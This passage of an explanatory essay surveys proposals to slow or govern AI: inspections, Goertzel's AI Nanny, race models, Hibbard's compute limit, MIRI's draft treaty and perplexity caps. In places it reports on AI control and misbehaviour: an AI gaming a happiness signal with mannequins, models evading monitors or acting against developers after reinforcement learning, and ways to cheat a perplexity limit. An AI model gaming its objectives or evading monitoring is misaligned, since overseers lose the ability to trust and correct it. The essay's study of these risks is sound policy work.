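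McGinnis, like Shulman and Armstrong, was assessing how well inspections would work for research that any competent group could do on ordinary machines. Inspection is easier if the most dangerous projects need large data centres. AMC Insights (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past arms-control inspections, reports that inspectors working for international institutions use remote monitoring eight to nine times as much as states inspecting each other. They have always-on cameras and seals at nuclear sites, and a network of 337 facilities for detecting nuclear tests. It recommends continuous monitoring of computing first, with visits as a backstop. States could also use their own satellites and intelligence services, as they did under the Cold War treaties, which forbade interference with such monitoring.

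This answers much of the early objection about watching every scientist, but a small project could still be hidden, and it would still be hard to tell a harmless computation from a dangerous one. In a talk on a later treaty proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, the speaker drew on MIRI's research to propose an international body that would enforce bans on large training runs, and acknowledged the same difficulty in identifying dangerous activity. MIRI had called a restrictive treaty difficult to enforce in 2010, but by the time of the talk it was helping to design one.

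### A guardian AI

The philosopher David Chalmers suggested that if superintelligence failed to arrive within a few centuries, the most likely reason would be that people, or human-level AIs, had decided against building it. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny...?* (2012), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI himself, described one way this could happen. He proposed having a machine enforce the decision.

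The AI Nanny would be more intelligent than people but not overwhelmingly so, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a large force of robots. Its programmers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have orders to stop technologies that threatened its mission and to work towards ending disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

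With that deadline, the Nanny amounts to a very long pause that the system itself would enforce. Goertzel also considered a version that would prevent superintelligence permanently. He expected that people might come to want such a guardian as AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology put more destructive power within reach. He presented the Nanny as an option worth considering and did not say that humanity should definitely build one.

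The proposal helps only if a Nanny is much easier to make safe than a full superintelligence. One reason to think it is easier is that an AI that barely changes itself does not have to preserve its goals through a million rewrites, which was the problem Yudkowsky and his colleagues worried about most. But the programmers would still have to specify those goals correctly and make the inhibitions hold in an AI smarter than they are. If they made a mistake, the Nanny would already control the world's cameras and robots. Goertzel's safeguard about majority opposition is especially hard to program, because the Nanny would have to predict what billions of people would think of an action they had never heard of.

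Like pivotal acts, the AI Nanny also raises the political question of who gets to switch it on. If the world's governments had to consent first, they would be giving up far more than any arms-control treaty would require. Without their consent, a private group or a single state would be placing everyone under permanent observation.

### A survey of the options

In *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2013), published by MIRI, Kaj Sotala and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy catalogued the proposals made so far. Much of the paper covers the design of AI systems and ways of confining them, but one long section reviews what society could do. They sorted those ideas into five groups: doing nothing, integrating AGIs into society, regulating research, enhancing human abilities and relinquishing the technology.

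Some people favored doing nothing because they thought AGI was too distant or not very risky, and a few because they would accept machines replacing humanity. Integration meant relying on laws, trade and good upbringing to keep AGIs in line, as they do with people and companies. It is most promising in a slow takeoff, when no single AGI is strong enough to ignore the law. Human enhancement included changing the body and copying minds into computers, so that people could keep up with AGIs.

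Proposed regulations varied widely in severity. Review boards might vet AGI projects for danger, much as ethics boards vet medical experiments. Governments might fund safety research or apply Bostrom's differential technological development. The most severe measure was international mass surveillance to catch people building AGI in secret. Sotala and Yampolskiy saw serious ethical problems with surveillance on that scale, expected strong political resistance, and doubted that the public would accept it for the sake of AGI risk alone. The amount of surveillance needed depended on how easily someone could build AGI in secret, which nobody knew.

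They generally favoured regulation, though they could not say which kind would work best. They argued that countries had successfully worked together to regulate many technologies, and that an AGI arms race was among the worst possible outcomes. They rejected relinquishment, including a legal ban on AGI and restrictions on hardware, because it had all the problems of regulation in a worse form and they knew of no general-purpose technology that humanity had ever given up for good.

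The last argument is sound against a permanent ban. For a temporary ban, the relevant question is whether countries have ever held back a useful technology for ten or twenty years. The survey's five families don't easily accommodate a temporary ban, which falls somewhere between regulating research and relinquishing it. Joy's word "relinquish" had framed the debate, and it suggests giving something up permanently.

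### Why a race is dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman shared Sotala and Yampolskiy's fear of a race. Their 2013 paper, *Racing to the Precipice*, gives a mathematical model in which several teams try to finish the first powerful AI and can move faster by neglecting safety.

In the simplest case, each team has a capability somewhere between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. A team scores 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins without one, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

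Cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/*μ*, and winning is worth *e* × *s* more to the team than losing to an equally careful rival. The cost is a less safe AI whenever the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n* if there are *n* teams. The two effects balance when

*s* = *μ* / (*n* × *e*)

and if this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With *μ* = 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose one fifth, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity between those five teams brings it down to 60%.

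In this model, a treaty could help without stopping anyone from developing AI, by merging projects or making rivals less afraid of each other. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that information about capabilities increases the danger. This is a problem for arms control, which depends on inspectors finding out what each side can do. If inspectors showed that two rivals were nearly level, and nothing restrained either one, both could take more risks.

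In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013, revised until 2016), Brian Tomasik, a writer mainly concerned with reducing suffering, asked whether charities should fund efforts to prevent such a race. He expected governments to take over AI development eventually. He thought that if the American military was not already ahead in secret, it would at some point confiscate the project from Google or Facebook. He listed many things that might help, including better verification, stronger international institutions, research on how arms races start, more trade and less nationalism. In the long run he favoured some form of global governance.

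Tomasik found discouraging evidence in the work of the arms-control scholar Ted Greenwood, who had concluded in 1986 that no agreement had ever stopped a technological change that the United States wanted and was able to pursue at the time. But he also pointed to successful bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers. These precedents are less helpful than they appear, because a state loses very little by giving up blinding lasers, while Tomasik himself described AI as "the ultimate arms race".

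A friend warned Tomasik that talking about a race to build advanced AI might start one. Tomasik quoted Chalmers, who had discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. They agreed that the United States would not try to prevent advanced AI, since that would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Tomasik took the warning seriously but decided that open discussion was not too risky, because the basic idea was already in popular films and governments that thought about it decades ahead would have time to negotiate before they panicked.

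His recommendation was lukewarm. World peace already had many supporters, and he suspected that direct technical research of MIRI's kind was worth more per dollar. He suggested donating to international cooperation mostly for effective altruists who did not want to fund MIRI. He was comparing charities for individual donors, who could fund some mathematics with a few thousand dollars but could not bring about a treaty. His argument therefore has little bearing on what governments should have done.

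### *Superintelligence*

Bostrom drew on much of this work in *Superintelligence* (2014). One chapter begins with the objection that controlling technology is futile because somebody will build whatever is feasible. He called a version of this claim the technological completion conjecture: unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

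He argued that even if the conjecture is true, it matters when a technology arrives, who builds it and in what circumstances, and that policymakers can influence all of these through funding and other means. He also noticed that scientists almost never use the futility argument against an increase in their own funding. *Differential technological development* reproduces his explanation of how the argument can tempt even a well-meaning person. Suppose a technology gives its inventors a small benefit and does a larger harm to everyone. Anyone who believes the harm will come regardless may as well build the technology and take the benefit. If every potential inventor thinks that way, they bring about the harm they believed was inevitable.

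Bostrom analyzed the speed of AI development mainly by distinguishing state risks from step risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as people remain in a certain condition, such as being unable to deflect an asteroid. A step risk comes with a single transition, such as the creation of superintelligence, and does not grow just because the transition is delayed. Delaying superintelligence means more years of state risk, but it may reduce the step risk if people use the time to learn how to control the machine.

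Suppose, using invented figures, that other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year and that superintelligence today would carry a 20% risk. A twenty-year delay adds about 2% of state risk, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from superintelligence to below about 18.4%. Twenty years of research would need to make only a modest difference, unless the other dangers are much greater than 0.1% a year. This calculation leaves out people alive now who would die before receiving the benefits of superintelligence. Bostrom recognised that someone who cares mainly about existing people has more reason to hurry.

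In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, the philosopher Gregor Betz (2017) mapped the book's arguments for and against slowing machine superintelligence. In favor of slowing it, he listed the existential risk and the principle of differential technological development, which Bostrom had used in 2002 to argue for early superintelligence.

On the other side, there is a more roundabout argument for starting a large superintelligence research effort soon. On this view, society will prepare seriously only when it takes superintelligence seriously, which will happen only once such an effort is under way. An effort that starts early has less existing technology to build on, so it takes longer to succeed and leaves more time for preparation. Bostrom gave this as an example of how a great danger can become an argument for haste, not as his own recommendation. Its weakest step is the assumption that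 an early effort stays slow. A large project may attract money and rivals as well as concern, which would shorten the time for preparation.

Bostrom was clearer about collaboration. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a page from an online reading group on his book, he thought it would make AI safer, spread its benefits more fairly, let projects share ideas about safety and reduce the damage from conflict. He also saw slower progress as an advantage, because it would allow more considered responses. Collaboration was a way to slow AI down without banning it, because projects that weren't competing would lose their reason to rush.

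An international project might need almost infeasible security, including near-complete isolation from the world. Bostrom wanted cooperation to start early, while nobody knew who would gain most, but he recognised that few governments yet considered AI important enough. Meanwhile, he proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. The principle includes no inspections or penalties, so a company could sign it without changing its behaviour.

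The policy researcher Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, thought many of these proposals depended on AI being easy to improve once someone had the key idea. A secret international project makes less sense if progress is gradual and takes a long time. He also doubted the race model's assumption that making AI safer always slows its development. Customers may reward a careful company, and a system that works closely with people may have to be safe to be useful. But he agreed that an AI arms race already existed, driven by firms as well as states. A treaty between governments would have to bind those firms too.

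In the table, a measure counts as recommended even if its author attached strong conditions. Nobody in the table raised money or hired staff to bring a measure about, so nobody reached the fourth grade.

| Measure | Work | Year | Verdict | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential technological development | Bostrom, *Existential Risks* | 2002 | Favoured, with superintelligence among the technologies to speed up | Recommended |
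| Pre-emptive force against states that refuse controls | Bostrom, *Existential Risks* | 2002 | Justified as a last resort; the example is nanotechnology | Recommended, conditionally |
| Arms-control agreement on AI | Shulman; Shulman and Armstrong | 2009, 2011 | Potentially very valuable, but very hard to verify | Analysed |
| Ban on AI, national or global | McGinnis | 2010 | Unworkable; state grants for Friendly AI are better | Analysed |
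| AI Nanny | Goertzel | 2012 | Worth considering | Analysed |
| Regulation of AGI research | Sotala and Yampolskiy | 2013 | Supported, though the best form is unclear | Recommended |
| Relinquishing AGI | Sotala and Yampolskiy | 2013 | Not viable | Analysed |
| International cooperation against a race | Tomasik | 2013 | Useful, but probably worth less than technical research | Recommended, weakly |
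| Slowing down superintelligence | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | 2014 | Arguments on both sides | Analysed |
| International collaboration | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | 2014 | Favoured, starting early | Recommended |

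## Who proposed limits on computing power, and how would they work?

On 26 May 2003 Yudkowsky challenged Bill Hibbard to name "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would improve the chances of a safe outcome if the government tried to enforce it. Yudkowsky said no supporter of AI regulation had yet met this challenge. Three days later Hibbard answered with a draft rule that included a limit on computing power.

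The argument had begun earlier that month. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, predicted that the most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers owned by wealthy organisations, not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. He expected those organisations to give their AIs goals like profit or military power. He wanted a public movement for regulation and an agency to monitor AI development, but not a ban, which he considered technically impossible.

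Yudkowsky agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but his reason, which he had already given in *Creating Friendly AI*, was that people with "truly insane amounts of computing power" might build an AI by brute force without understanding it. He did not use this to argue for limiting large computers, although taken alone it is a good argument for doing so. In 2001 he had dismissed the idea of halting the growth of computing power. He told Hibbard that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the problem well enough to have written the guidelines themselves.

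### Hibbard's draft regulation

Hibbard's rule applied to any machine that could perform at least *N* mathematical operations per second and could learn, meaning that its responses changed over time. Such a machine would have to start with human happiness as the only thing its training rewards. A program trained by experts in human behaviour would recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language. Hibbard wanted *N* to be high enough to spare ordinary work such as weather forecasting and low enough to rule out machines much more intelligent than people. He guessed 10^15, based on the opinions of various experts. Owners of harmless learning programs that needed more could apply for an exemption, and inspectors would check how they used it.

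He described a strict way and a looser way to enforce this. Under the strict version, only a government project could build learning machines above *N*, just as only the government may build nuclear weapons. Teams within the project could compete, and the national academies of science and engineering would oversee reviews of every design. Hibbard expected the project's huge budget to draw talented designers away from illegal work. Under the looser version, private projects could get a licence if they accepted inspectors on their design teams and convinced the inspectors that the design obeyed the rule.

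Hibbard proposed building controls into chips to find illegal projects, because chips are everywhere but few factories make them. People in the industry were already discussing using that concentration to put copyright protection into every chip, a scheme Hibbard opposed but whose method he borrowed. Every chip faster than *N*/*M*, with *M* at 1,000 or 10,000, would detect when it was working with many others on one tightly connected problem, and would shut down unless its owner had an inspection certificate. Alternatively, the government could forbid open sales of such chips and reserve them for inspected server centres. The police would also recruit informers, since an ambitious project involves many people and some of them will quarrel. Treaties would forbid military use of learning machines above *N* and create bodies modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects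 nuclear sites.

Hibbard then listed developments that could wreck his plan. Somebody might find a way to build computers that performed 10^30 operations per second for $100 million. Goertzel's AI project, Novamente, might reach human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations per second. Or, he joked, Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire geniuses to build an unsafe AI in a remote part of Kazakhstan. The plan did have a gap there. A PlayStation 2 performed about 6 × 10^9 operations per second, so a million of them would have exceeded *N* six times over, although each was far too slow to need the built-in check. Hibbard had no remedy for any of the three, and wrote that no plan could meet every contingency. Faster hardware, better algorithms and hidden clusters are still the main technical objections to limits on computing power.

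Yudkowsky replied that an AI rewarded for signs of happiness could satisfy its goal with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins", and would appear to work until it was strong enough to replace people with them. He also thought Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard answered that a truly intelligent machine would learn to connect happiness with family, freedom and meaningful work. In the passages Hibbard quoted, Yudkowsky did not object to the limit on computing power.

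The mannequin objection is strong, because training a machine to produce the signs of a good result does not guarantee that it will care about the result. But the objection only undermines the happiness rule. An inspector can count operations without knowing anything about an AI's values, so the computing limit could have been kept without the rest, though neither man separated it from the happiness rule.

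### Why a fixed limit ages

A machine running at Hibbard's limit of 10^15 operations per second would perform about 3 × 10^22 operations in a year. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 to train GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020, so training it at that limit would have taken about ten years. The limit looks strict, since hardly anyone considers GPT-3 a danger to humanity.

Yet one H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at the low numerical precision common in AI training. Hibbard expected machine intelligence to appear first in the kind of facility that ran at 4 × 10^13, a twenty-fifth of that speed. His rule was meant for the largest projects, but it would now cover any laboratory with about $30,000 to spend on a chip. His limit for single chips became outdated even sooner. He thought 10^12 operations per second would be plenty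 for pictures and sound at home, but the PlayStation 5 performs about 10^13.

Hibbard's choice to limit the rate of computation fits his idea of AI as a mind that learns while it runs, since the computer's speed limits how fast such a mind can learn and think. Companies now do most of the training before they release a model, in a long run whose result depends mainly on the total number of operations, so a limit on that total is closer to what regulators care about. Speed still matters in practice, because a training run that takes ten years is of little use to a company in a race and gives inspectors more time to find it.

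Limits on total operations also become outdated, though more slowly. Faster chips make 10^24 operations cheaper, so inspectors have more people to watch, but they do not change what those operations can achieve. Better algorithms weaken the limit more, because they let a developer get a more capable AI from the same total. A legislator who wants to hold capability constant therefore has to keep lowering the limit.

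### From chip factories to compute governance

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen examined the scarcity of chip factories more closely in his 2012 essay *Slowing Moore's Law*. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gwern was interested in delaying brain emulation, copying a human brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. Emulation would need enormous amounts of cheap computing, which depends on ever more advanced factories. Each factory cost billions of dollars, and rising, so few companies could afford one. Gwern concluded that governments could delay emulation by regulating the factories worldwide. He also judged the factories vulnerable to attack by states but not by terrorist groups.

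The reasoning applies equally to any AI that needs a lot of hardware. It was also more practical than most earlier discussion of bans, because it focused on a few buildings instead of every programmer. But slowing chip production would hurt everyone who uses computers, including in medicine and science, and it would leave all existing chips in use. Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected hardware restrictions the following year, along with the other forms of relinquishment. The idea had been analysed but had no organised support.

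The idea of limiting computing power gained support after researchers noticed how much of it the best AI systems were using. In *AI and Compute* (2018), OpenAI's Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated that the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown 300,000-fold in under six years, when Moore's law alone would have given roughly sevenfold growth. Most of the growth came from buying more chips and running them for longer. Such spending is visible, and few organisations could keep up with it.

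Policy researchers developed these observations into compute governance, the attempt to influence AI by controlling or monitoring computing power. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that this is practical because large data centres are easy to detect, computing power is easy to measure, and the supply chain is extremely concentrated. Governments can also deny someone chips more easily than an algorithm that people have already copied. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The United States had already used this concentration in October 2022 to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, but its motive was military and technological rivalry.

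Measuring an owner's chips is easier than proving what the chips have been used for. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model, Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a way to check. Each chip would periodically store a short fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The owner would keep a record of every training run, including the data, the program and saved copies of the unfinished model. An inspector would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the owner which run had produced them. The inspector could then check the record by repeating short stretches of that run. An owner who invented a smaller, legal run would struggle to make it reproduce the fingerprints.

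Sampling makes this affordable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a forbidden run has left fingerprints on 1% of an owner's chips. An inspector who examines 300 of them at random has a chance of

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

of finding at least one. If the run has touched only one chip in a thousand, the same sample catches it about 26% of the time, and the inspector needs some 3,000 chips to get back to 95%.

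Inspectors cannot sample a chip that is missing from their list, so Shavit also wanted governments to track chips from the factory onwards. Shavit's chip only keeps a record, unlike the one Hibbard had imagined, which would not work without a certificate. This gives the owner less reason to tamper with the chip, but it means that an inspector may learn of a violation only after it has happened.

### Thresholds in law

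When governments wrote quantities of computing into law, they used them as thresholds that triggered duties. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the results of safety tests. They also had to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster that fast could in theory perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days, so this rule identified who could train a powerful model quickly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

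The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Like the American order, the Act lets a company train a model of any size, so neither threshold is a cap on computing power.

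The thresholds' usefulness also depends on how companies improve AI. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that AI laws were largely based on the assumption that progress would come from larger pretraining runs, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. By then companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. This takes computing power when people use the model, which isn't included in a count of training operations.

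After pretraining a model, developers refine it through post-training, for instance by having it practise mathematics problems and rewarding correct answers. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, the stages of training differ in how much ability they add for a given amount of computing, and training a model to reason probably gives higher marginal returns in current systems. Two models trained with the same total amount of computing can therefore differ considerably in what they can do. This is tolerable for a reporting requirement, because a threshold that catches a few harmless models only creates some paperwork for their developers. It is a more serious problem for a cap, because nobody may build a model that exceeds it.

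### MIRI's draft agreement

Drafts of actual caps began to appear in 2023, the year Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for a ceiling on computing power that would fall over time. That November, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The most detailed plan came two years later from MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the articles of a treaty, with commentary and precedents, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The report is over fifty pages long, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

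The draft forbids any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring by the coalition of member states, and smaller runs need neither. GPT-3 would fall into the middle range. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations and would be illegal to repeat. Existing models could stay in use. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI, and they call their figures guesses that need further study.

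To enforce these limits, the coalition would first find the chips through mandatory reporting, supply-chain records, intelligence work, electricity monitoring, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. It would track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep a cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips, while the coalition developed tamper-resistant controls inside the chips that would allow more uses with fewer visits.

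The table converts the limit of 16 into training time, assuming that an H100 performs 10^15 operations per second and that every machine runs constantly at full speed. Real training runs often reach less than half that speed and so take more than twice as long.

| Total operations | One H100 | 16 H100s | Cluster at 10^20 operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 (monitoring begins in MIRI's draft) | 116 days | 7 days | 100 seconds |
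| 3 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 10 years | 7 months | 50 minutes |
| 10^24 (forbidden in MIRI's draft) | 32 years | 2 years | 3 hours |
| 10^25 (threshold in the EU's AI Act) | 317 years | 20 years | 28 hours |
| 10^26 (threshold in the US order of 2023) | 3,170 years | 198 years | 12 days |

A person with the largest unmonitored cluster would need at least two years, and probably more than four, to complete a training run large enough to break the ban. The same person could pass 10^22 operations within weeks without approval, and no inspector would be on site to notice. The limit on clusters therefore helps enforce the ban much more than it helps enforce the rule on supervised runs. A group could also spread a forbidden run over a hundred legal clusters connected by the internet. This would be slower and harder than training in one building, but the draft has to rely on intelligence and informers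 to catch it.

Better algorithms are the bigger problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. The smallest cluster that inspectors must watch would then shrink at the same rate, from 16 chips to about 5 after one year and 2 after two years, and after three years they would have to watch even single chips. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

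The draft therefore restricts research as well. Members would prohibit work that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, but would allow work on specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only known methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

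This brings back the "incredibly intrusive monitoring" that Shulman and Armstrong had considered the main obstacle in 2011. Controlling chips was supposed to make it unnecessary to watch scientists, and for a few years it might. But this cap is meant to last decades, which depends on controlling ideas. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they defend it as the only way to prevent consumer computers from becoming dangerous and needing surveillance themselves. Their argument is convincing if progress continues at anything close to a factor of three per year. It is much less clear that governments could stop that progress by interviewing researchers, because a new algorithm may fit on one page, and AI systems that can do research would let a small secret group accomplish more.

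The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council that could later admit others. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused without global enforcement, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Countries outside the agreement would be unable to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If a country pursued superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. The draft calls the strongest measures "protective actions" and includes a process for settling disputes first. Bostrom made a similar case in 2002 for using force against states that refuse controls, but here the target is AI.

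Critics worry that a system for tracking chips and researchers could serve a dictatorship. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but think the present course is worse, because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence could hold unrivalled power. Their argument depends on superintelligence coming soon. If it is decades away even without limits, the surveillance would start immediately but provide little protection for a long time.

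Another concern is that, because the draft lets data centres remain, a country that quit the agreement could start large-scale training at once. Destroying the chips and their supply chain might give others a decade or more to respond, but it would also end the ordinary uses that the draft is meant to preserve. Others object that capping developers leaves a stock of unused hardware, called a hardware overhang, that could make later progress sudden.

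Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but warned that advances in AI could undermine it. They accepted that the political will did not exist and proposed reaching the full agreement in stages. MIRI was now paying a team to design the kind of regulation that Yudkowsky had asked Hibbard to name in 2003.

### Limiting capability instead of computing

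If better algorithms make a compute cap obsolete, one alternative is to limit the capability that algorithms and chips produce together. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed this for its own industry. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

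Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads the text piece by piece and, before each new piece, gives a probability to everything that might come next. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on be the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came, and let *T* be their number. Then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_T) / *T*

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. These must be losses, because perplexity cannot be below 1. If they use natural logarithms, as in the formula, perplexity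 fell from about 2.7 to 2.2. Each small drop brought new abilities, from fluent conversation to results on open problems in mathematics.

Unlike a limit on operations, a limit on perplexity automatically accounts for more efficient pretraining, which lowers a model's perplexity even when the number of operations stays the same. For this reason, a commenter quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considered perplexity "directionally much better than just compute".

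Altman and Brockman would let the limits loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and would require developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what the models do. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed, or what would happen to one that didn't. Hibbard's two-page email was more specific on all three points. OpenAI did publish its scores, even though they tell competitors how far its models have advanced.

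Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the losses of Anthropic's own models and offered to work on shared measures, but gave three reasons why loss alone is a poor basis for a limit.

His first was that loss does not reflect what a model learns after pretraining. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives his figures, which compare OpenAI's models on a combined index of capability. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1, which OpenAI trained to reason, scores 142.5 and GPT-4o scores 127. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

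OpenAI's history suggests this would be a large gap. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses, so nearly all of the company's progress between them came from later stages of training. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed almost all of that progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov looked for the same effect in reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as among the best downloadable models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' private models behave similarly, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that they do, especially since a cap would push companies to put all their effort into the other stages.

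Kaplan's other two objections concern how companies would react. They could easily change their training so that the reported loss got worse without making the model weaker. They would also rely more on reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that follows pretraining, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for it and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, a badly designed limit could make AI more dangerous at a given level of ability. Kaplan has an interest in the outcome, since his company competes with OpenAI under whatever rule they adopt, but the figures on o1 and o3 support his first point.

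In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describe an extreme way to cheat such a limit. A developer could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z because it gives that letter a probability of zero. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the model's perplexity on any text with a Z would be infinite. An auditor would catch that trick immediately but could miss a subtler one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover conclude that either everyone must trust the companies or competent outsiders must read their training programs and data. They think such outsiders could easily assemble a shared set of test texts, which would address the difficulty of comparing scores from companies that split text into pieces differently.

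They worry more that researchers at a capped company would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. Someone could steal the discoveries, or the company could apply them all at once when the limit loosened. They would therefore prefer to limit research on pretraining algorithms too, much as MIRI's draft treaty does. They still favour OpenAI's proposal as it stands, provided a reasonable third party oversees it, because even a temporary delay gives people time and a flawed standard can be improved. That seems right as long as companies do not treat the weak standard as a substitute for a stronger one.

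Kaplan proposed tracking three things besides loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly thinks that the share of development work done by AI and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. These measures are more closely tied to the danger than perplexity or a count of operations. However, a company has to train a model before anyone can test how well it evades monitors, and Scher and colleagues argue that dangerous systems must be stopped before that point. An inspector can estimate the operations in a training run before it starts, from the number of chips and how long they are booked.

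## What was a pivotal act, and did anyone plan one?

Unlike a compute cap, a pivotal act would not require states to agree. Yudkowsky described a forerunner of the idea in *Creating Friendly AI*, where he also argued against regulation and relinquishment.

### One operating system for the solar system

Yudkowsky hoped that the first AI to surpass people would be Friendly, and called this AI the Transition Guide. He thought it would probably develop nanotechnology by the fastest available route and then become the "Sysop" (system operator) of the solar system, and later of all human space. Everyone alive could move into a computer and receive a six-billionth share of the solar system, or stay on Earth. People could do what they liked with the matter they owned, but if someone tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, the attempt would fail, as a program does when it tries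 an illegal operation.

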